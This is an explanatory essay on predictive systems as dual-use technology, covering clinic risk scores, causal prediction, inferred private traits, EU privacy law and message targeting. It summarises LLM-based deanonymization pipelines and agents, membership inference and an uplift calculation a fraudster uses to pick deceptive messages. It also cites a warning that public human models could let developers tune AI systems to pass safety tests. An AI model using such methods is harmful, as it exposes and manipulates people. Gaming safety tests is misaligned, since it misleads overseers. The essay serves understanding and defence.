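# Predictive systems as dual-use technology: manipulation, privacy, harmful intervention and the conditions for release

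## Predictive systems, decision support and dual use

A predictive system is a model that outputs probabilities or simulated outcomes about people or the world, together with the software that delivers those outputs to a user. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may develop sepsis, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and universities to find students who may drop out. In most of these settings, a person or an institution still makes the decision, at least formally, and the system's output is one input to it. This arrangement is usually called decision support, and it is already common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in decisions about release before trial.

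Some of these systems predict poorly. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test in which a widely used sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. But better accuracy would not remove every danger. A correct estimate of who is about to give up a treatment helps a swindler as much as it helps a doctor. The doctor may also respond to it in a way that leaves the patient worse off.

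### What goes in and what comes out

Every predictive system takes a description of what someone knows, written x below, and returns an estimate of something unknown, written Y. The systems differ mainly in what Y is.

In *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up*, Wu, Shaw and colleagues (2026) built a risk score from the records of 115,822 people receiving HIV treatment at 167 health facilities in Haiti. The inputs include how often and how recently a patient collected drugs, saw a clinician or had a viral load test, and where the facility is. The score is the probability that the patient will fail to return within 28 days of a scheduled drug pickup, estimated for four dates between three months and a year ahead.

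A forecast predicts an event or a quantity. *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (2026) uses the example of the decline in public attention to an event over a fixed period.

In a simulated population, a language model produces the answers that real people might give to a questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers took panelists who had answered one of three American surveys, used each person's characteristics to make an AI double of them, and asked the doubles the same questions. A double that models a particular person from data about them is called a digital twin. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the simulated polls differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points. For example, 97% of the simulated Hispanic adults were likely to follow the football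 World Cup, compared with 42% of the real ones.

Richer data about each person may help. Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, and the agents scored 85% at reproducing the participants' survey answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this score is relative to how accurately the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, the agents match 68%. Agents built from demographic facts alone scored about 70% on the same scale.

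A world model predicts the results of actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that turns a history of observations into an internal picture of the present state, takes a candidate action, and returns a probability distribution over what comes next, including any reward or safety cost. A robot's planning software can use these predictions to compare several sequences of actions before the robot moves. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot approaches a half-hidden obstacle. If the model's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it.

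### A clinic and its 1,700 flags

A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 patients on a long-term treatment, and 10% of them will stop within the next six months. The clinic's model for identifying patients at risk of stopping correctly flags 80% of those who will stop and wrongly flags 10% of those who will not.

| | Will stop | Will continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
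| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,700 flags, 800 (47%) are right, even though the model catches 80% of the patients who will stop and wrongly flags only 10% of those who will continue. Nine times as many patients will continue as will stop, so the model produces more wrong flags (900) than right ones. The share of flags that are right therefore depends on the base rate, which is the share of all patients who will stop. With the same model, 14% of flags would be right at a base rate of 2%, and 84% at a base rate of 40%.

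Real systems show the same effect. In Haiti, 7.7% of patients dropped out in the first quarter. The model that Wu and colleagues selected caught 77% of them, and 33% of its flags were right. The review *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy* describes a Nigerian model by Ogbechie and colleagues with error rates close to the invented clinic's. It caught 81% of the patients who interrupted treatment and wrongly flagged 12% of the others, but 83% of its flags were right. These figures imply that roughly four in ten of the patients in the test data interrupted treatment. The share of a model's flags that are right therefore depends on the population as well as the model.

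Two further properties describe the probabilities behind the flags. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will stop above those who will not. It is commonly measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will stop has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. A useless model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If the clinic sees only flags and no finer scores, such a pair is in the right order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and tied 26% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.85.

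A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, among patients to whom it gives a 20% probability of stopping, about 20% should stop. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every patient would then look safe.

The Haitian model errs in the other direction, overestimating risk for the patients it ranks highest. Its AUC in the first quarter was high, at 0.896, but every patient in the top tenth had a predicted risk of about 72% or more, and only 46% of that group dropped out. Wu and colleagues had trained the model with an extra penalty for missing a patient who drops out, which probably pushed the scores up. This matters little if a health worker uses the list to decide whom to phone first, but telling a patient "you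 have a 72% chance of dropping out" would misinform them. *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, a systematic review of models that predict interruptions of HIV treatment, lists insufficient reporting of calibration among the field's critical shortcomings.

### What will happen, what will happen if we act, and what we should do

So far the clinic can only predict what will happen. It estimates P(Y | x), the probability that a patient with record x stops. This probability applies to patients under whatever care the clinic was giving when it collected its data.

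A nurse deciding whether to phone a patient needs a different probability, P(Y | x, do(a)), to predict what will happen if she calls. It is the probability of Y when someone carries out action a on patients with record x, whatever care they would otherwise have received. The "do" notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes setting an action from observing that it took place. The causal effect of the call is how much it changes the probability of stopping, compared with no call.

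Even a large set of old records may not contain this second number. Consider 1,000 patients with identical records. The nurses noticed that 200 of them sounded discouraged at their last visit, but nobody wrote it down. Suppose the following is true of these 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | Stop if phoned | Stop if not phoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged | 200 | 30% | 50% |
| Others | 800 | 6% | 10% |

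The nurses phoned the 200 discouraged patients and left the rest alone. Calls make every patient less likely to stop, but in the records, 30% of the phoned patients stopped, compared with 10% of the others, because the nurses phoned those already at higher risk. If the clinic phoned all 1,000 patients, 10.8% would stop, and if it phoned nobody, 18% would. The causal effect of phoning is therefore a reduction of 7.2 percentage points, but neither rate appears in the records. A model trained on the records would predict the overall rate of 14%, which would be perfectly calibrated as long as the nurses kept choosing whom to phone in the same way. If the clinic cut the calls, the prediction would immediately be too low.

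*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that, in models of road traffic, conditioning on a recorded action is the same as intervening only when the action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. The nurses' calls did carry extra information, because they indicated that the patient sounded discouraged. Public announcements can mislead in the same way. Officials tend to issue them when public attention is near its peak, as *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* observes, so attention would soon fall even without an announcement.

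Recording each patient's mood would not fix the clinic's estimate either. The nurses phoned every discouraged patient and nobody else, so the records include no discouraged patient who went without a call. One standard requirement for causal estimates, listed by Liu and colleagues, is that every kind of patient must have had some chance of each treatment. A trial that assigns calls at random meets this requirement and also removes the problem of the unrecorded mood. Few predictive models in medicine start from such data. Clinical models inform treatment decisions but "do not respect causality", in the words of *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which tries to build models that do.

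Even with a correct P(Y | x, do(a)), the clinic must still decide what to do, and that depends on what each outcome is worth and to whom. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive operation whenever the probability is 10% or higher accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. When clinicians from different countries discussed the threshold, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. They could all have had the same model and data, because they disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake was. Some of the clinic's patients also stop for good reasons, such as side effects that outweigh the benefit, so a lower rate of stopping is not automatically better for them.

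### One prediction, several users

A capability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. In arms control, the term usually refers to goods with civilian and military uses, but the clinic's model is dual-use even though it has no military use.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of stopping treatment within six months. A nurse at the clinic phones to ask what is wrong. An insurer with the same prediction raises the patient's premium, or declines to renew the policy where the law allows it, because lapses in treatment lead to expensive hospital stays. A fraudster who has stolen the predictions offers a cheap fake alternative to people who are tired of the real treatment. The prediction is the same and equally accurate in all three cases, but the users differ in what they want and what they are able to do.

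They also differ in how much the 900 false flags matter. The nurse wastes some calls. The insurer overcharges 900 people for something they were never going to do. The fraudster hardly minds, because the list raises his chance of reaching a wavering patient from one in ten to nearly one in two. A model can therefore be useful for fraud even when it is too weak for a medical decision.

Scores intended for several kinds of buyer already exist. FICO (2011), the American company known for its credit scores, announced a score for how likely a person is to take prescribed medication, and named physicians, pharmacy benefit managers and pharmaceutical marketers among those it would help. The company needed no prescription records, only data available from third parties. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs predict medication adherence with patient scores* mentions home ownership and job status, and reports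 that FICO expected doctors and health insurers to have bought scores for two to three million patients by the end of 2011. Insurers have also built their own scores. In *Predicting Medication Adherence*, Kirby, Holloway and colleagues describe one at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana. These examples show that this kind of prediction had buyers with quite different interests from the start, but they are not evidence of abuse, and an insurer may well want its customers to take their medicine.

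In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of 29 research directions and their possible side effects, Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early warning about much more detailed models of people. One direction is modelling human cognition, including attention, memory and planning. Critch and Krueger see good uses for it, which they compare to an assistant realising that his employer has missed the last line of a long email and prompting her to read it again. But they call the research dual use, because anyone who can predict what a person will overlook or believe can exploit it. With a sufficiently detailed model of someone, a deceiver could choose a belief and work out what that person would have to see or hear to adopt it. They point to social media platforms, which already model their users to keep them engaged.

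Critch and Krueger's other concern is about testing. An independent institution could use precise models of humans to run simulated safety tests on new AI systems, provided that it kept the models private. Once the models are public, a developer can tune a system to pass the tests. Publication would therefore undermine a safeguard as well as help manipulators. Critch and Krueger describe this as a possible outcome that should be avoided, but they don't predict that it will happen. The Pew results suggest that cheap simulations of whole populations are still crude, but a deceiver needs a good model of only one person, and the interview-based agents come closer to that.

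The harms at issue are these:

- A model can reveal facts about people that they never disclosed.
- Someone who can predict how a person will react can choose the message that works on that person.
- An accurate prediction can prompt an action that makes things worse.
- A forecast can help to bring about its own outcome, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that models which harm patients in this way can still show good discrimination or calibration.
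- A model of what actions lead to can help an attacker choose between plans.

People have proposed four gates against them, a gate being a condition that must hold before a model, an answer or an action goes ahead:

- Developers show that the system works for its intended use before anyone relies on it.
- The owner gives the model and its data only to approved users.
- A check on each answer estimates the harm it could do and withholds it above a set limit.
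- A person with real power to refuse makes the final decision.

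## Predictions as invasions of privacy

A patient at the clinic may have told nobody that she is thinking of giving up her treatment. The clinic's model can flag her anyway, because other patients' records show what tends to happen before someone stops. The flag is inferred data, which means information about a person that a model derives and the person never disclosed. Predictive systems can expose people in three ways:

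- **Attribute inference:** someone who knows who a person is uses a model to estimate a trait that the person has kept private.
- **Re-identification:** someone who holds a record or a text without a name works out whose it is.
- **Extraction:** someone with access to a released model recovers information about the people whose records trained it.

### Inferring what a person has not disclosed

A developer can build a model to infer a hidden trait by collecting ordinary facts about people whose trait is known and training the model to predict the trait from those facts. Anyone with the model can then enter the same kinds of facts about a new person and get an estimated probability that the person has the trait, even if that person was not in the training records.

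Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted personal traits from Facebook Likes, which were public by default at the time. Their 58,466 American volunteers averaged about 170 Likes each, and some had taken personality tests or answered surveys. Kosinski and colleagues compressed each person's Likes into at most 100 numbers, fitted a simple regression for each trait, and tested it on users left out of the fitting. The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American from white users, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, 0.88 for gay and straight men, and 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on popular pages such as "Britney Spears".

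The 88% result for gay men is an AUC, which measures how well the method ranks gay men above straight men, not how many of its guesses are right. An AUC of that size roughly allows a cut-off that catches 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men. In the study, 4.3% of the men were labelled gay. Among 1,000 such men, the cut-off would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so about 15% of the flags would be right. The labels came from a profile field in which users stated whom they were interested in, so the study tested the method on men who had disclosed their orientation. Men who hide theirs may behave differently online.

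The best-known story about inferred data is much weaker evidence. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that the retailer Target used its female customers' purchases to score how likely they were to be pregnant. He also told of a father near Minneapolis who complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, and who later apologised because she was pregnant. The account of the scoring draws on interviews with a named Target statistician, but the story of the father comes from one unnamed employee. Target disputed Duhigg's reporting without giving details. Duhigg did not show that Target sent the coupons because of the score, and they may have been part of an ordinary mailing. Even if the story is true, it is one correct guess, and we don't know how many customers who weren't pregnant received the same coupons.

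Language models removed the need to collect training records for each trait. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. In the main test, nine models guessed up to eight traits for each of 520 real Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, and it cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. After a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

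"Right" here means that GPT-4 agreed with Staab and colleagues, who read the profiles and labelled them by hand. They could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, and they dropped labels they were unsure of, but they did not check the labels with the Reddit users. The study shows that a model could match careful human readers cheaply, but it does not show how often both were wrong about the actual person.

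A newer study of real conversations, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), checked a model's guesses against users' own answers. It analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age bracket, gender and country. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described themselves, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer the three traits from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal for gender and country. The filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity,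 so place names left in ordinary questions may have helped the model infer country.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It classed half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An average score therefore does not distinguish the people whom the model exposes from those about whom it makes confident but wrong predictions.

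Sophisticated models aren't always necessary to infer personal traits. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on real Reddit comments. These often predicted traits such as gender and country of origin better than a naive guess, though that is a low bar.

*Beyond PII* (2025) notes that few real texts come with personal facts their writers have confirmed, so other researchers use synthetic text. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had a language model play each person and discuss their troubles with a second model. They told the first model to treat personal details as private. From the chat alone, another model could recover 33–41% of the 21 facts in each profile. Its first guess was right for 76.5%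 of the facts it inferred. All but one of the chats revealed at least one sensitive mental health fact, such as medication use or the severity of depression. This is close to what the clinic might learn if it gave its patients a chatbot. But the chats are synthetic, and a model playing a patient may include clues that a real patient wouldn't, or clues that are especially easy for another model to interpret.

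### Putting a name to anonymous text

Traits can add up to an identity. Latanya Sweeney's classic estimate was that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. Attacks of this kind used to need tidy tables of data or a patient investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the work on ordinary posts, in four steps:

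1. A language model reads someone's anonymous posts and extracts clues, such as jobs, cities, interests and writing style.
2. Software turns the clues into a list of numbers and finds the known people whose lists are most similar.
3. A stronger model compares the leading candidates with the posts and picks one, or declines to pick.
4. The attacker keeps only matches above a chosen level of confidence, which trades fewer identifications for fewer mistakes.

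Lermen and colleagues tested this on real accounts from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tried to match each LinkedIn page to the right account among about 89,000. At a confidence level where 99% of the claimed matches were right, they identified 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, identified 0.1%. In a separate test, an AI agent with web search identified 226 of 338 account owners from only a description of each account. It gave 25 wrong answers and cost $1–4 per profile.

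Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier targets than most, because someone who links a forum account to a professional page is not trying to hide. Every person in the matching test also had a true match among the candidates. A real attacker often searches for someone who isn't among them, and then every match is false. Lermen and colleagues argue that a cautious attacker's rate of false matches should be similar for real targets, though the success rate may not be. People who write more are also easier to match. When the researchers linked Reddit users across film forums, with 90% of claimed matches correct, they correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films.

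Interviews released by the AI company Anthropic offered a more realistic target. The 1,250 professionals interviewed had agreed to publication, with direct identifiers removed, and most were promised in the interview script that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched project descriptions in the scientists' interviews to published papers and named 6 of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues named 9 of 33, though they could check these matches only by judgement. Both studies selected scientists who discussed specific research. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%.

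Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure who the interviewees were, so Wen and Li also built a synthetic test with known answers. They generated 822 interviews from public web pages about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best model configurations named 47–48% of the subjects. Neither this rate nor the 3.4% from the real interviews is an estimate of the risk to an average person. The gap between the two rates has at least two causes. Every synthetic subject had a public web page that matched the interview, and in the real data Wen and Li could count only the identifications they could verify.

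The synthetic test is better suited to comparing defences. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, masking names and places lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one model still named the subject in 85.3% of them, because details such as a job, a project and a span of years can together identify someone. Even without web search, three open models named 15–28% of all 822 subjects from what they had learned in training.

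### Extracting records from a released model

Extraction threatens people whose records a developer has already used to train a model. A model usually fits its training records slightly better than other records, and in a membership inference attack, the attacker uses this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study of one AI system, summarises two versions of the attack, both of which compare the released model with models that the attacker trains.

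Suppose an attacker has the record of a patient called Ana and trains many models like the clinic's, half with her record and half without. The models trained with it assign an average probability of 80% to what happened to Ana, and the others assign 65%. If the clinic's model assigns 79%, her record was probably in its training data. The attacker already had the record, but has now learned that Ana is probably a patient at this clinic, which is itself sensitive information if the clinic treats HIV.

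Model inversion infers a missing detail in a person's record. The attacker knows most of the person's other details and the model's output for them, tries each possible value of the missing detail, and keeps the one that best explains the output, allowing for how common each value is. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues used this method to predict patients' genetic markers from a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Language models can leak information more directly. *Hidden Risks of Jev* recounts how Carlini and colleagues got a model to repeat passages of its training text word for word, including personal information.

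Differential privacy limits such leaks. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The developer adds random noise during training so that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here M is the training procedure, and ε is a number the developer chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including Ana's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.105. An attacker who starts with even odds that Ana's record is in the data can become at most 52.5% sure of it by studying the model.

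But this guarantee concerns Ana's record, and much of what a model reveals about her doesn't come from that record. Dwork and Aaron Roth illustrate this in their 2014 textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, with a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes then raises his premium. The study has made him worse off, but the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if he had not taken part. Differential privacy is designed to permit this, because the point of the study is to learn such general facts.

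The clinic's model works in the same way. If it learns from thousands of other patients that people who miss two pickups often stop, it will rate Ana as high-risk when she misses two, whether or not her record was in the training data. Enough noise to hide that pattern would also make the model useless to the nurse. Fredrikson and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of warfarin dosing, where noise strong enough to prevent the inversion attack also worsened the recommended doses, raising patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. The attack depended partly on the general relationship between genes and dose, which doctors also need. To that extent it was attribute inference, and could work on patients who had never been in the data.

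Adding noise during training is even less relevant to the Reddit users in *Beyond Memorization*, because GPT-4 received their comments in the prompt. Staab and colleagues write that inference can threaten the author of any text that someone enters into a model, whereas memorisation threatens only the data in its training set.

### Why one person's refusal does not protect her

Privacy rules often rely on consent, so people who don't want a company to know something can decline to share it. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that prediction undermines this protection through what they called the tyranny of the minority. If a minority of people disclose a trait along with ordinary facts about themselves, a model can estimate the trait for everyone else for whom the same kinds of facts are visible.

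Suppose 2,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients agree to let their records train the model and 8,000 refuse. The clinic can still score all 8,000, because it needs their pickup dates to dispense their drugs. If one of the 2,000 later withdraws her record, the model hardly changes. Differential privacy guarantees this, because the same inequality that keeps Ana's record from showing in the model also ensures that withdrawing it makes almost no difference.

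Ana could try to withhold the inputs instead. That works if the prediction needs facts that only she can supply, but a company can get its inputs from third parties, as FICO did for its medication score. She would also have to guess which harmless-looking facts reveal what she wants to keep private. Kosinski and colleagues warn, for example, that avoiding explicitly gay pages may not be enough to hide one's orientation.

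This argument has limits. If nearly all patients refused, the clinic could not train a good model, so refusal can work collectively, though not individually. The argument also assumes that the volunteers resemble the people who refuse. If they don't, the refusers get worse predictions, but this doesn't give them privacy, just as the women whom Llama 3.3 classed as men did not gain privacy from the error.

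The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff concludes that privacy needs a collective component. In *Predictive privacy* (2021), he argues that a prediction violates a person's predictive privacy if it estimates sensitive information about her from many other people's data, without her knowledge or against her will, and leads to decisions that affect someone's wellbeing or freedom. On this view, Ana's control over her own record leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the people who agreed to share theirs also helped to expose her. They may have had good reasons to agree, and none of them could know who would be scored later.

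### Does a guess take anything?

One objection is that a guess takes nothing from the person it is about. Someone who estimates a 60% chance that Ana will stop treatment has only combined facts he was entitled to know, as any observant friend might, whereas a burglar who reads her diary takes private information from her. He may also be wrong, and it seems odd to say that he has invaded her privacy by believing something false.

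The usual reply is that a wrong prediction can still harm people, because others act on it. Patients the clinic wrongly flags pay the same higher premium to the insurer as those who will stop. Kosinski and colleagues make the same point about offers sent to women predicted to be pregnant, which in some families could endanger an unmarried woman even if she isn't pregnant. Governments also act on such predictions. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) summarises reports on China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system that checks people's behaviour for signs of supposed instability and has prompted interventions on uncertain evidence.

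The objector can answer that the wrong then lies in the premium or the police visit, and that we should regulate those. This is partly right. If an analyst computes Ana's risk, tells nobody and deletes it, it is hard to say what she has lost, and under Mühlhoff's definition it would not be a violation because no decision follows. But most scores don't stay with one analyst. A stored score can reach people Ana never dealt with, and she may have no way of finding out why her premium rose. If we regulated only the final decision, her protection would depend on her noticing it.

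The comparison with an observant friend also fails because a friend can make only a few guesses about a few people, while at $1–4 a profile, someone could try to identify every member of a support forum. When a guess about Ana is true, it can affect her in the same way as if someone had read the diary. The objection is therefore a reason to leave idle guesses unregulated, but it gives little reason to do the same for databases of them.

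### How European law treats inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and a few other matters. Article 9 bans organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. For some years it was unclear whether the ban covered data that didn't state a sensitive fact but let someone infer it.

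In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing data that can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, by comparison or deduction, counts as processing sensitive data. Lithuanian law required certain officials, and heads of publicly funded organisations, to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

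Two later rulings extended this to uncertain and even false inferences. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about the online pharmacy Lindenapotheke, it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. On this reasoning, a score that uses home ownership and job status to predict whether someone takes her medicine could well be health data. The court has not said how weak an inference must be before the protection no longer applies.

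Scoring Ana therefore needs a legal basis that concerns Ana, which partly answers Barocas and Nissenbaum's complaint. The model itself is harder to regulate. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their data from it. A model could pass this test and still predict sensitive facts about millions of other people, whom the law would protect only when someone used the model on them.

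In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when coded data counts as personal data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had passed comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data isn't automatically personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. Both the ruling and the proposal depend partly on how much effort re-identification would take, and Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that this effort is falling quickly for free text. A file that was anonymous for a recipient in 2022 may no longer be anonymous, even though its text is unchanged.

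Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that people need more than control over data. Earlier case law gave people little power to challenge the conclusions organisations draw about them. In 2014, the Court of Justice held that immigration officials' legal analysis of an applicant was not the applicant's personal data. The GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data doesn't help much with a probability either. If a patient with a 60% risk of stopping treatment continues, the 60% may still have been a good estimate.

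Their proposed "right to reasonable inferences" covers inferences that are hard to verify, feed into important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. The GDPR contains no general right of this kind, though it has separate rules on fully automated decisions. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that a clinic's model of an individual patient, used to plan treatment, should not be reused to rate insurance risk without fresh justification, review and consent.

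Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the insurer that wanted to use the clinic's flags would have to disclose how often they are wrong and justify using pharmacy visits to set a price.

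## Using predictions of people to manipulate them

A fraudster who has stolen the clinic's predictions knows which patients may be wavering, but he still has to decide what to say to them. A model of how each patient would respond could help him. The nurse also has to choose her words. Whether either of them is manipulating patients depends on how the messages work as well as on what the sender wants.

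### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a weakness in how she decides. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what is affecting her choice. The weakness may be common to most people, such as a tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, or specific to one person at one time, such as grief or debt. Persuasion openly offers reasons that she can weigh. Coercion removes her acceptable alternatives, but she knows that this is happening, as when a robber demands her wallet.

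Persuasion, coercion and manipulation could each bring Ana back to the clinic. A nurse persuades her by explaining that the illness usually returns when people stop treatment. The clinic coerces her if it refuses to treat her for anything else until she comes back. It manipulates her if its software delays a message until late evening because a model predicts that she will be too tired to think of objections. This would be manipulation even if returning would be good for her health, because the definition concerns only how the influence works.

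A true message is harder to classify when a model has selected it. Suppose the model predicts that Ana is much more likely to return if a message mentions her daughter, and the nurse writes that her daughter needs her to stay well. This looks like persuasion, because the reason is real and Ana can weigh it. But she doesn't know that software picked it from dozens of reasons because she would find it hard to resist. One test is to imagine the nurse adding, "We mention your daughter because our model predicts that this will bring you back." If Ana would still find the reason a good one, the message was mostly persuasion. If the reason would no longer move her, the message depended on hiding how it was chosen.

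The philosopher Michael Klenk disputes that manipulation must be hidden, since people can recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. He argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. On his view, the nurse manipulates Ana if she chose the message only because it works, even if she would willingly explain how she chose it.

### Choosing a message for each person

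A sender who can predict responses can turn the choice of message into a calculation. For a person i with record xᵢ, a message m and an outcome Y that the sender wants, the gain is

gain(i, m) = P(Y | xᵢ, do(m)) − P(Y | xᵢ, do(no message))

The sender estimates how much each available message would raise the chance that a person does what the sender wants, and sends the one with the largest gain, or nothing if no gain is positive. Marketers call this uplift modelling. The data about the person can include traits that they never disclosed and another model inferred.

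Suppose the clinic wants Ana and another patient, Ben, to return for their next pickup, and has three messages to choose from. The table gives each patient's probability of returning, with the gain in brackets.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 80% |
| Reminder of the date | 54% (+4) | 88% (+8) |
| Offer to discuss side effects | 68% (+18) | 81% (+1) |
| Warning about relapse | 45% (−5) | 84% (+4) |

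The clinic should offer to discuss side effects with Ana and send Ben a reminder. The warning would make Ana less likely to come. If the nurse has time to contact only one of them, it should be Ana, because contacting her raises the probability that she returns by 18 percentage points, while contacting Ben raises his by 8. Ben is more likely than Ana to return after his best message, but he would probably have come without it.

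For the fraudster, Y is the purchase of a fake treatment, which neither patient would buy unprompted. If he advertises a low price, the probability of a sale is 2% for Ana and 3% for Ben. If he claims that the product has no side effects, the probabilities are 12% for Ana and 1% for Ben. If he makes a one-day offer, they are 5% and 4%. So he sends Ana the claim about side effects and Ben the one-day offer.

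The nurse and the fraudster ran the same calculation, and both used the fact that side effects trouble Ana. The nurse invites her to solve the problem, while the fraudster lies about it. The formula has no term for that difference, or for whether a message gives a good reason or exploits a weakness. A sender who only maximises the gain will therefore manipulate people whenever manipulation works best.

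Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar calculation to negotiations. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, they trained a small language model to predict the likely replies to each thing a negotiator could say, with a probability and a value for each reply. In their example, a buyer has a 60% chance of accepting $90 and a 90% chance of accepting $80. The expected revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower one, so the seller asks for $80. The model estimates outcomes such as revenue, the other party's trust and leaked secrets separately, and the user decides how much each one matters. A clinic and a fraudster could use the same predictions and differ only in how much importance they give each outcome.

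In simulated purchases, a negotiator acting for the customer scored 273 on average with these predictions, compared with 195 when it chose among its own candidate actions without them. But language models played all the parties. Pham and colleagues also trained the predictor by repeating each action 50 times from the same saved moment, which shows directly what the action leads to. A sender can't replay a conversation with Ana, so they must try messages at random on many people like her or trust a simulation.

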